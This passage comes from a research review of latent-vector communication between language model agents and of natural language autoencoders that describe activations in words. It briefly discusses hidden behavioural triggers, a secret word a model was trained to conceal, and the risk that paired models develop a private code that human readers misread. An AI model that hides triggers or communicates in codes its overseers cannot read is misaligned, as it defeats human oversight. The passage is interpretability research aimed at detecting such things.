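4. The receiver, which has also read its task as ordinary text, chooses its actions.

The receiver and the adapter learn together. One part of the training loss rewards correct actions. Another rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message than to a message from another task. This second part alone would encourage odd outputs, so a third part keeps the receiver's predictions close to those it would make after reading the plan in words. For about the first 2,000 training steps, the receiver hardly distinguished right messages from wrong ones, but then it quickly learned to. Without the adapter, it completed about 4% of tasks.

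The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. "Familiar" and "new" are the benchmark's own split into seen and unseen tasks.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B, familiar | Qwen2.5 7B, new | Llama 3.1 8B, familiar | Llama 3.1 8B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent message | 70.5 | 65.4 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| Latent message from another task | 61.4 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| No message | 62.1 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 58.4 |
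| Separate agent trained with written plans | 67.1 | 64.9 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| Separate agent trained without plans | 65.7 | 62.7 | 67.2 | 70.3 |

Without the message, the Llama receiver scored 12.5 points lower on new tasks. But an agent that had never used plans did almost as well as the one with latent messages, so most of that drop probably came from removing an input the receiver had been trained with. Compared with the agent trained on written plans, the one with latent messages scored 3.3 points higher on familiar tasks and 0.5 higher on new ones with Qwen, and 1.4 and 0.1 higher with Llama. With a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, the gain was also 3.3 points on familiar tasks but 6.7 on new ones. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, written plans did better overall, though latent messages were slightly ahead on the hardest level.

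Du and colleagues also trained a Llama receiver on messages from Qwen, and it did about as well as with messages from its own family. They take this as a sign of understanding between different models. But the adapter and the receiver had learned from Qwen's messages, so the result shows that a receiver can learn another model's format. It doesn't show that the two models' concepts matched beforehand.

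### Compressing the message to eight positions

A full message has roughly 440 vectors. To shorten it, Du and colleagues trained a new sender that produces a fixed number of vectors. The sender feeds each hidden state back in as its next input, without writing any words. They froze the receiver and trained the sender so that the receiver would act on the short message as it would on the full one.

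With eight vectors, the receiver completed 66.4% of familiar tasks, compared with 70.5% with the full message and 62.1% with no message. The eight-vector message took 0.20 seconds to produce, while the full message took 9.19 seconds. Du and colleagues call this performance competitive, which is accurate for familiar tasks. On new tasks, the receiver completed 60.5% with eight vectors and 62.1% with no message. Both figures varied by about two points between runs, so there is no sign that the short message helped. The sender may have learned a compact code for the kinds of task in its training data, which would be of little use for communicating anything unfamiliar.

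### LatentMAS: a relayed working memory

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, a method that needs no training. It relays the KV cache, a store that language models already keep. In each layer, the attention step computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every position in the text. The key helps set how much weight later positions give that position, and the value holds the information they take from it. Models save the keys and values in the cache to avoid computing them again.

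1. The first agent reads the question and a description of its role. It then takes its last hidden state, converts it into the format of an input vector, and feeds it back in, repeating this for up to 80 steps.
2. The system copies the keys and values from every layer, both for the text the agent read and for the latent steps.
3. It places them in front of the next agent's own cache, so that agent can attend to them as if it had processed the material itself.
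4. A planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn, and only the solver writes text.

All four agents are copies of one model, so the cache needs no translation. The conversion in the first step uses an alignment matrix:

e = hWₐ, where Wₐ ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

Here h is the hidden state and e is the new input. W_in is the table of vectors for input tokens, W_out is the table the model uses to score the next token, and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, the closest equivalent to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square.

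Across nine benchmarks, Zou and colleagues report that a chain of four agents using LatentMAS scored an average of 14.6% higher than a single model. The gain over the same chain communicating in text was 2.8%, or 4.6% when specialists worked separately and a summariser combined their results. The 2.8% appears to be a relative gain, because the 24 comparisons for the four-agent chain show an average gain of only about 1.5 percentage points, ranging from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 5.4. LatentMAS also ran about four times as fast as the text teams and produced 71 to 84% fewer tokens.

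The paper calls the transfer lossless and calculates that one latent step can express as much as 236 to 471 tokens, depending on the model. Like the 40,000 bits often quoted for a hidden state, these figures measure how much a vector could hold and don't show how much a receiver can use. The relayed cache also includes everything the sender read. Sending that part may be efficient, but it is copying, much like pasting the sender's text into the receiver's prompt.

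Another way to avoid training is to combine the sender's activation with the receiver's partway through the receiver's computation, then let the receiver continue from the result. Ramesh and Li did this in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* and report improvements of up to 27% over communicating in text, with less than a quarter of the computation.

### Signalling and listening

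The receiver's accuracy may improve even if the message contains no useful information from the sender. The extra vectors may give the receiver more computation, lead it to answer more carefully, or repeat a question it already has.

Communication needs both positive signalling, where the message varies with what the sender observes or does, and positive listening, where the message changes the receiver's behaviour. A probe on the message tests only signalling, so to test listening we have to change the message while keeping everything else the same.

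*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* shows that networks can learn to send informative messages that their recipients mostly ignore. Pairs of small networks played games in which each could send a symbol before choosing an action, with new payoffs every round. The symbols predicted the senders' actions, so the networks appeared to be communicating. The researchers then retrained the networks with every message replaced by a random symbol. In the simplest game, the link between the message sent and the action was almost as strong as before, at 0.198 compared with 0.202. In the original games, changing a message had almost no effect on the other player in 89 to 99.9% of cases, depending on the size of the game. The link existed because each network used the same layers to choose its message and its action, and it nearly disappeared when separate networks made the two choices.

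The researchers also warn against testing whether a message is useful by deleting it. A network can fail on any input unlike those it was trained on, so a drop in accuracy after deletion doesn't prove that the message contained useful information. Replacing the message with a real one about something else is a better test.

### Replacing the message

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) turned this comparison into an audit and applied it to LatentMAS. They kept the receiver, its prompt and its settings fixed, and changed only what it received from the sender.

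1. With no message, the receiver answers alone.
2. With a message from another example, it gets what the sender produced for a different question in the same benchmark. The message has about the same length and the usual structure, but the wrong content. Each question gets four of these, and the audit averages the results.
3. With a self-generated message, the receiver produces its own in the same way and with the same amount of computation.
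4. With the true message, it gets what the sender produced for this question.

The total effect of communication then splits into two parts:

true − none = (other − none) + (true − other)

where each word stands for the receiver's accuracy in that condition. The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the value of content specific to the question.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the true message changed the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by −1.00 point, which looks like no effect. The split is

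−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

Receiving a message did about six points of damage, and the right content recovered five of them. The receiver was using the content, even though communication as a whole gained nothing. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, the same model improved by 15 points:

15.00 = 8.33 + 6.67

More than half of this 15-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem, so the sender's ideas accounted for less than half of it.

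| Benchmark and model | Questions | Runs | Total effect | Any message | Specific content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

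On GSM8K, both parts change sign with the larger model, but this could easily be chance because 2.29 points on 60 questions is fewer than two questions. If the reversal is real, the message helps whatever it is about, and the right content does harm. The evidence for the smaller model is stronger, since the 95% confidence intervals for both of its GSM8K effects exclude zero. On MATH-500, the interval for its content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

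The self-generated message tests whether the receiver needed a sender. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the receiver's own message did two points better than the sender's, though the interval for this difference includes zero. The receiver could apparently have worked out the useful content itself. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's message beat the self-generated one by 10 points, but it beat messages about other problems by only 1.88. It is unclear why a message about a different problem would help more than the receiver's own message about the problem it was solving, and this result may be due entirely to the small sample of 40 questions.

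Zhang and Emu do not say why messages about other problems help, but the scoring may explain it. The receiver could write at most 2,048 tokens, and an answer the scorer couldn't read counted as wrong, so a message that only made the receiver write less would have raised its score.

Interlat's gain can be split the same way. For Llama on new tasks, a message from another task raised success from 58.4% to 63.4%, and the right message raised it to 70.9%. About 5 of the 12.5 points came from receiving any message, and 7.5 from its content. Interlat's training rewarded the receiver for treating the wrong message differently, so part of those 7.5 points may be a trained reaction to mismatches.

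### When the receiver needs the message

On ordinary benchmarks, the receiver has the question and can often answer it alone, so a small content effect may only mean that the message was redundant. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this with a larger audit that included tasks the receiver couldn't solve without the sender. The sender saw four invented facts, each pairing two random strings, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel". The receiver saw only a question about one of these facts, with four answer options.

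With the true cache from LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache containing irrelevant facts, it answered 24% correctly, about the same as guessing. With a cache from another example, 64 to 65% of its answers matched the correct answer for that other example, which is clear evidence that it used the cache's contents.

On standard benchmarks, the content effect almost vanished. Cheng and colleagues gave each model 500 questions in each of five runs. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with both the true cache and another question's cache. Qwen3-4B gained 1.52 points from the true cache, well below the 5.17 that Zhang and Emu found with 100 questions. In all seven comparisons with Qwen3 models, the effect was smaller than 2.8 points, the margin Cheng and colleagues took from LatentMAS's reported gain over text. That margin is generous because the gain in points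 averages only about 1.5, but several estimates are precise enough to pass a stricter test.

Cheng and colleagues also showed, on the medical benchmark MedQA, why deleting the cache is a misleading test of whether its specific content matters. Setting the whole cache to zero lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by 0.4. The receiver needed a normal cache in that position, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from.

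They then gave the invented facts to two other systems. KVComm relays only some layers of the cache, and Cache-to-Cache uses a trained map to convert one model's cache so that a different model can use it.

| System | True message | Irrelevant facts | Another example's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 24% | 11% |
| KVComm, 11 of 36 layers | 32% | 24% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 21% | 23% |

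KVComm conveyed a little information, and Cache-to-Cache conveyed none that the test detected. The test may not have suited Cache-to-Cache. *Latent Cache Flow* explains that Cache-to-Cache translates token by token and needs both models to read the same text, whereas this test deliberately gave them different texts. Cache-to-Cache could still help when both models read the same question, but then the receiver already has the information.

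Even LatentMAS was not always lossless. With Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, the receiver scored 84 to 86% when it got the facts through the cache and nearly 100% when it got them as text.

Perfect scores on invented facts are also weak evidence that a cache can communicate concepts, because the receiver only had to look up which string went with which, and text worked equally well for that. Cheng and colleagues' results show that a cache can convey what the sender has read, but not whether it can convey a way of grouping cases that the sender worked out and the receiver lacked.

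### Taking LatentMAS apart

The alignment matrix is the only part of LatentMAS that converts vectors from one format to another, so it should affect accuracy if the latent steps depend on precise content. Zou and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3% on three benchmarks. A 2026 ablation, *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, replaced it with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and found no statistically significant loss on any of three tasks.

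The two results conflict, and the choice of model could be one reason. Some models use the same table for incoming tokens and for scoring, so W_out and W_in are the same. The formula then normally gives the identity matrix, and replacing it with the identity matrix changes nothing. A non-significant result also doesn't prove there was no effect, especially with few questions.

The ablation also found that removing the transfer between agents altogether gave similar or better results on mathematics and science. On code, the latent team did better than a single agent, but much worse than a team that communicated in text. The latent team also did better on code with a random matrix of matching spectrum than with the computed one. Zou and colleagues had found some of their largest gains over text on code, so the latent team's advantage over text seems to depend on details of the set-up.

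*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examined the hidden states in a team of four agents. Probes could identify the task and each agent's role almost perfectly. They could also detect whether an answer was correct, but this signal was just as strong in a single model working alone. The agents' states were also highly redundant with one another. The states show positive signalling, but a receiver gains little from a message that repeats what it has already computed.

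### Messages between diffusion models

Models that learned to communicate provide stronger evidence of content. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used diffusion language models, which start with masked text and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. Each message was four vectors of 128 numbers. The researchers kept the models fixed and trained a separate adapter for each of three tasks.

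| Task | No message | True message | Another example's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts split between two agents | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Finding a code in the other agent's table | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions with one key fact for each agent | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

The content effect is the difference between the last two columns, which is 63.6, 100.0 and 34.0 points. When the researchers changed a single fact on the sender's side, the receiver switched to the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9% of cases in the first task and in all cases in the second. This shows that the receiver used the content it was sent, and did so as the task required.

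However, most of the 34-point content effect on the science questions came from the wrong message, which lowered accuracy by 25.8 points. The true message raised it by only 8.2 points.

The training also makes it doubtful that the messages conveyed concepts. For the two tasks with the larger model, the adapter first learned to make the message preserve the requested slot, the code, or the letter of the correct answer. A sender could then succeed on a science question by transmitting one of eight letters, which takes three bits. Reusing an adapter on a different kind of task gave no detectable benefit, which would be expected if each adapter had learned a code for its own task. Gazzaev and colleagues did not compare their channel with text.

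Timing mattered more than the number of messages. On the science questions, one message just before the final answer gave 87.8%, compared with 80.8% for four exchanges along the way. In the code task, a single late message reached only 10.8%, because one agent knew which slot to look up and the other had the table, so the first had to send a request before the second could reply. A transfer may therefore fail because the message came at the wrong time, even if the vectors contained the needed content.

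### What text leaves out

The case for latent messages depends on the assumption that a model represents something useful that it cannot put into text. Wenzel (2026) set out to support that assumption in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* but ended up arguing against it. The study compared three channels: full activations, a sparse version made with a sparse autoencoder, and text.

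The sparse version was 28 times smaller than the full activations, yet a probe could still use it to tell concepts apart with 99.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 80.4% when the model communicated through text. Wenzel then converted a model's activations to text and back to activations. In this round trip, 88% of the sparse autoencoder's features disappeared, and different features took their place.

Wenzel also tested communication between different models. After a Procrustes rotation between Llama and Mistral, the nearest vector was the right one 92% of the time. The linear alignment still lowered performance by 3 to 10 points, and nonlinear methods reduced that loss.

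The advantage that latent messages showed in earlier results disappeared when the receiver had to perform a task. On tasks that involved concepts in more than one language, the latent channel matched text but never beat it, and adding latent features to a text message didn't help. Wenzel concludes that the features lost in text mostly or entirely encode surface form, such as wording, rather than the meaning the tasks required.

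The choice of tasks gives this interpretation some support. Details of English wording should be of little use for recognising the same concept in another language, while any extra meaning in the latent message should have helped, but none did. However, text already conveys a concept well when it has an ordinary name in both languages. The same result would appear if the lost features did contain meaning but the tasks didn't require it. Wenzel accepts that showing an advantage for latent messages would take harder tasks with more complex concepts.

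The probe's error rate rose from 0.6% to 19.6%, which is also hard to explain on the surface-form reading. If text had lost only wording, a probe for concepts should have done about as well on either side. Either text lost some information about the concepts, or the probe had been relying on wording that happened to correlate with them, as the sweetness detector did with red peppers. Testing the probe on paraphrases would help distinguish these explanations.

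*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) changed the script, language, wording or meaning of 300 sentences, one property at a time, and measured how many active sparse autoencoder features each pair of versions shared in a model with 27 billion parameters. It concludes that the features appear to encode abstract meaning that largely survives a complete change of surface form. If that holds for Wenzel's models too, a round trip that kept the meaning should have preserved far more than 12% of the features.

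Changes in the context around a message may explain some of the loss. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding context to a prompt, or wrapping it in a different format, changed the set of active features more than small local edits did. A round trip can place the same idea in a new context, so features could disappear even if both the wording and the meaning survived. The 88% is therefore a poor measure of how much meaning or surface form was lost.

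Wenzel's negative result on the tasks is better supported than the explanation for it. Text was good enough for concepts that already have names, even though the measured difference between the channels was large. A probe accuracy of 99.4% is strong evidence of signalling, but it did not predict any advantage for the receiver, so measuring only the message is not enough to show that the receiver benefits.

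### What a message is true of

Swapping messages shows that their content matters, but not what that content is. An older experiment, described in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, offers a way to find out. Andreas and Klein (2017) trained a small speaker network and a small listener network, without any language data, to play a game with coloured shapes. The speaker saw up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and sent the listener a vector of 64 numbers. The listener saw the same objects without the marks and had to identify the targets.

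People had described the same targets in words, for example as all the green objects that aren't triangles. To compare a vector with such a description, Andreas and Klein gave the listener the same vector with other scenes and compared its choices with the objects that fit the description. Agreement in the original scene would show little, since the vector and the description both pick out the right objects there.

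| Theory of what the vector means | Objects correctly predicted | Whole scenes | All sampled scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human description | 92% | 63% | 35% |
| Only exact copies of the original targets | 74% | 27% | 5% |
| Random choice | 50% | 0% | 0% |

About a third of the vectors therefore agreed with the human description in every sampled scene. The vectors were also closer to general descriptions than to lists of the original objects, as we would want from a concept.

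The messages also had some compositional structure. Andreas and Klein fitted one linear map meant to turn any message into its negation, such as "green" into "not green". When the listener received the mapped messages, its choices agreed with the negated description on 97% of objects. For 45% of messages, they agreed in every sampled scene. The corresponding figures for a similar map that combined two messages with "and" were 90% and 37%.

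The speaker and listener had learned together from scratch, so the vectors only had to work for one listener in one simple game. The method would also suit language models. It could show whether a receiver sorting cars uses a message drawn from sentences about red tomatoes as "red" or as something narrower.

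## Describing activations in words

Wenzel found that text conveyed named concepts just as well as activations did. If words are good enough, we could translate an activation into a description that a person or any other model can read. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models that learn to do this. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of the information needed to specify it. But the description may also contain false statements, and most of the debate about the method is about how a partly false description can still produce an accurate reconstruction.

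### The round trip

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built natural language autoencoders for three Claude models and several open ones. Each uses three copies of a language model. The target, which stays fixed, is the copy whose activations we want to read. The verbaliser describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation.

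1. The target reads a text, and the system records the activation h at one token. For the Claude models, the researchers mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They scaled every activation to length 1, so a description doesn't have to convey the length.
2. The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation h takes the place of one token's vector in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes a description z, made of a few short passages with fewer than 500 tokens in total.
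3. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned map converts its activation at the last token into the rebuilt activation ĥ.
4. Training makes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible.

This process can't start with plain copies of the target, because the verbaliser has never received such an activation as input and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read many text snippets and listed what a language model would probably be using to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

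After the warm start, training no longer uses the summaries. The reconstructor learns through ordinary regression, and the verbaliser through reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from its earlier writing helps keep the text readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction kept improving.

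### What the reconstruction score includes

The fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after training. The trained descriptions therefore miss 20 to 40% of the variance, but as with sparse autoencoders, this doesn't mean they miss 20 to 40% of the concepts. Besides noise and small but important distinctions, the missing variance may include details of wording that don't fit into 500 tokens, or information that the model can't express in language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that may be unable to name a hidden trigger for some of its behaviour, even though other methods can detect the trigger.

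The variance that the descriptions do explain isn't necessarily conceptual either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore get a respectable score by quoting the recent text.

One experimental version, which read activations from 12 neighbouring positions instead of one, did move in this direction. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version, and it scored about 0.8. The standard version quotes much less, but a score of 0.6 or 0.7 doesn't show by itself that a description contains anything more abstract than the last few words.

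### Whether the words have their ordinary meaning

Two models that train together could develop a private code. If they used "trademark" to mean anger, for example, the reconstruction would be excellent even though human readers would misunderstand the description. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Each change lowered the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the fraction much more, as expected, because condensing removes content.

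Denamganaï repeated the paraphrase test on an open autoencoder for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, using a model that was not part of the autoencoder to rewrite the descriptions. He compared how far each rewrite moved the rebuilt activation with how far it moved when the description was replaced by one of an unrelated activation. The median paraphrase moved it 2.1% as far, while shuffling the individual words moved it 15.2% as far. So the reconstructor reads the descriptions as something close to ordinary English. But one paraphrase in twenty moved the activation more than 25% as far, and nothing in the text of those paraphrases distinguished them from the rest.

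A stronger check is to edit a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The steering worked about half the time. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

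The new description in this test contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. With the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, although the researchers hadn't added "odd" to the description. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the result didn't seem to reproduce with the public version of the model.

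Failed edits are also hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced the activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. The description may therefore have been right about Opus 4.6, and the edit may have failed because it was made at the wrong layer.

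### False claims

The descriptions contain many false statements. When the target read a passage about Korean historical records, the description correctly identified the subject but also named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training.

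The descriptions' claims about the theme of a text were true more often than their claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading descriptions for their themes and using other methods to check what they suggest. That's sensible advice for an investigator, but communication often depends on details. If a description reliably conveys "a warm colour" but not which one, someone using it to sort peppers by colour would put about half of them in the wrong crate.

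*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reran the training on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. One might have expected better training to solve the problem, because deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one did.

Training rewards a phrase for moving the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not the phrase is true. Naming a king of the right dynasty may help to place an activation among Korean histories, even if the king never appears in the text. Because the reconstruction can depend on a false claim, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks separately whether each claim is true of the source and whether the reconstruction depends on it.

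In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) show that the score depends little on truth. They warm-started a Qwen autoencoder on implausible statements instead of sensible summaries. After training, a language model judged 99.3% of its statements implausible, but it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the normal version. Denamganaï reports that the share of plausible claims in the normal version also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. The judge must have been strict to pass so few, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions.

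Bazzani and Mossing directly rewarded truth by having Claude judge the claims in the descriptions and adding its scores to the reward. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the standard autoencoder wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with Claude's scores mentioned only a "university setting". Adding the scores for just the last 50 training steps made the claims considerably more accurate with little extra vagueness, but it also made the descriptions less likely to mention a concept that they had injected into the activations.

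### Identification and discrimination

Denamganaï predicted from his point about generative games that descriptions would be good for identification (finding which activation a description belongs to) and poor for discrimination (telling true from false accounts of the same activation).

He tested this on the same Qwen autoencoder, with activations from 40 real conversations. Ideally, people would have judged the accounts, but he needed too many judgements for that, so he used the reconstructor as a stand-in. It turned each account c into an activation, and the score was the cosine similarity

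cos(AR(c), h)

where AR(c) is the activation rebuilt from the account and h is the real one. The autoencoder's own description counted as the true account, and it won a comparison if it scored higher than its rival.

| Rival account | Comparisons won by the true account |
|---|---|
| A description of another conversation's activation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same description with one false claim | 60.2% |
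| The same description with one word replaced mechanically | 48.0 to 50.9%, depending on the method |

Another model made the rivals in the second row by changing one claim and keeping at least 96% of the wording. In one case, it changed "trademark" to "copyright". Denamganaï kept only the rivals that a judge confirmed had a different meaning, which left 35 conversations.

The 60.2% result has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which puts it about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. If the reconstructor had no ability to discriminate, a result at least this far from 50% in either direction would occur about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%. The standard error implies a spread of about 40 points between conversations, so an experiment would need around 120 conversations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of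 60% from guessing. The data are compatible with either no discrimination or a modest amount, since even at the top of the interval the false account would win more than a quarter of the time.

The geometry explains why one false claim matters so little. The rebuilt activation was already about 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing one token moved it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For a move at exactly right angles, the new error is

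arccos(cos 22° × cos 1.6°) ≈ 22.06°

so the error grows by only 0.06 degrees, which matches the average Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. The score penalises a true account in new words far more than a false account in the old words.

The experiment has several limits besides its size. It tested a single autoencoder, and only on claims that the conversation could settle, such as the user's subject. It did not test claims about the model's plans or intentions. It also relied on the autoencoder's original claims being true. Such claims are often false, so some comparisons may have been between two false ones, which would push the result towards 50%.

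The reconstructor also differs from the human reader it stands in for. A person who had just read "trademark" in the description would immediately choose the account containing that word, whereas Denamganaï argues that the reconstructor should do at least as well as a person because it trained with the verbaliser and its score uses the real activation. That person would find it harder to judge whether the description was right. The experiment helps with this question because it shows that training put almost no pressure on the verbaliser to choose "trademark" over "copyright". The information may still be recoverable. On an easier task with superficial changes to the wording, a small trained classifier separated original from altered descriptions with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the cosine and 0.5 for guessing. Nobody has reported how such a classifier does on the false claims.

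### Pointing at a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) go further in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a reconstruction score can support the part of a description that identifies a state, but not the part that says what the state does. Suppose a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that in this state the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

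The obvious objection is that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word identified a state that affected the answer. But they reply that this state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that each of these would respond to the steering in the same way. Only the model's behaviour under steering helped settle the matter, and the reconstruction score contributed nothing. Šekrst and Geld propose putting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description in separate fields, and treating each explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

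The argument is convincing about the score but less so about communication, because people often communicate a concept by pointing to one the receiver already has. "The Lone Star State" doesn't explain why a model represented Texas, but a receiver who knows of Texas can use the phrase to identify it. When the receiver has no suitable concept, pointing fails, and communication depends entirely on the explanatory half, which nobody has checked.

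### Information missing from the model's own answers

Descriptions can also reveal information that the target doesn't give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blogger, the historical period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English, using 32 phrasings for each question. The model read either the text or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing.

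The activations therefore contained clues that the model didn't use in its ordinary answers, as they did in the probing study of harmful behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred all three properties much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the clues were also in the text. Some of the improvement may come from the verbaliser itself, which is a complete language model with additional training and can draw inferences that the target never drew. The experiment shows that the information could be recovered from the activations with the verbaliser's help, but it doesn't show that the target had a concept of, say, a Thai speaker's English.

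Bazzani and Mossing tracked several abilities over 500 training steps, across four versions of the autoencoder. All the abilities improved sharply in the first 100 steps, but then they diverged, and not all of them kept improving.

| What the descriptions had to reveal | Change after the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the model had learned to conceal | Improved for most of training |
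| A concept injected into the activations | Improved for most of training |
| A plausible method behind an immediate answer to a maths problem | Declined |
| The historical period of a book | Declined |
| Whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer | Little change |
| The age group of a blogger | Little change |

Reconstruction kept improving the whole time, so the score would have been a poor guide to when to stop. Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons why useful information fails to appear in a description:

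- The activation may not contain it. To know whether a hint caused an answer, we need to know what the model would have done without the hint, and one activation may hold little information about that. Other researchers found that several methods for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.
- The activation may contain it, but mentioning it may not improve reconstruction. Training then replaces it with something that does, such as a quotation. This would explain why performance on maths and historical periods declined.
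- Mentioning it may improve reconstruction, but the verbaliser may not have learned to do so yet. More training should then help, as it did for the secret words.

These explanations call for different remedies. For example, if the information isn't at the chosen layer and position, we have to check others. A version of the autoencoder that read 28 layers at once was better at revealing both concepts injected at an early layer and some of the secret words. So when a description omits a concept, that is no better evidence of the concept's absence than a failed probe.

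### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation and a question about it, such as which language the text is in, and answers in words. Unlike an autoencoder, it learns from questions with known answers. For example, a hidden instruction might tell the target model to talk about quantum mechanics, and the oracle has to infer that subject from an activation. Researchers can ask an oracle directly about a concept that an autoencoder may never mention.

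The question can also suggest the answer. If we ask an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian, it can give a plausible reply without using the activation much. An unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to study why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a user writing in English. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, although nobody had asked about it. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

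The researchers also turned their verbalisers into oracles with some extra training. These oracles did better than one trained directly from Opus 4.6, but a simpler method, which first trains a model to reproduce the preceding text from an activation, was often about as good and required fewer resources. Rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by about 10%, and they also confidently made up answers. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

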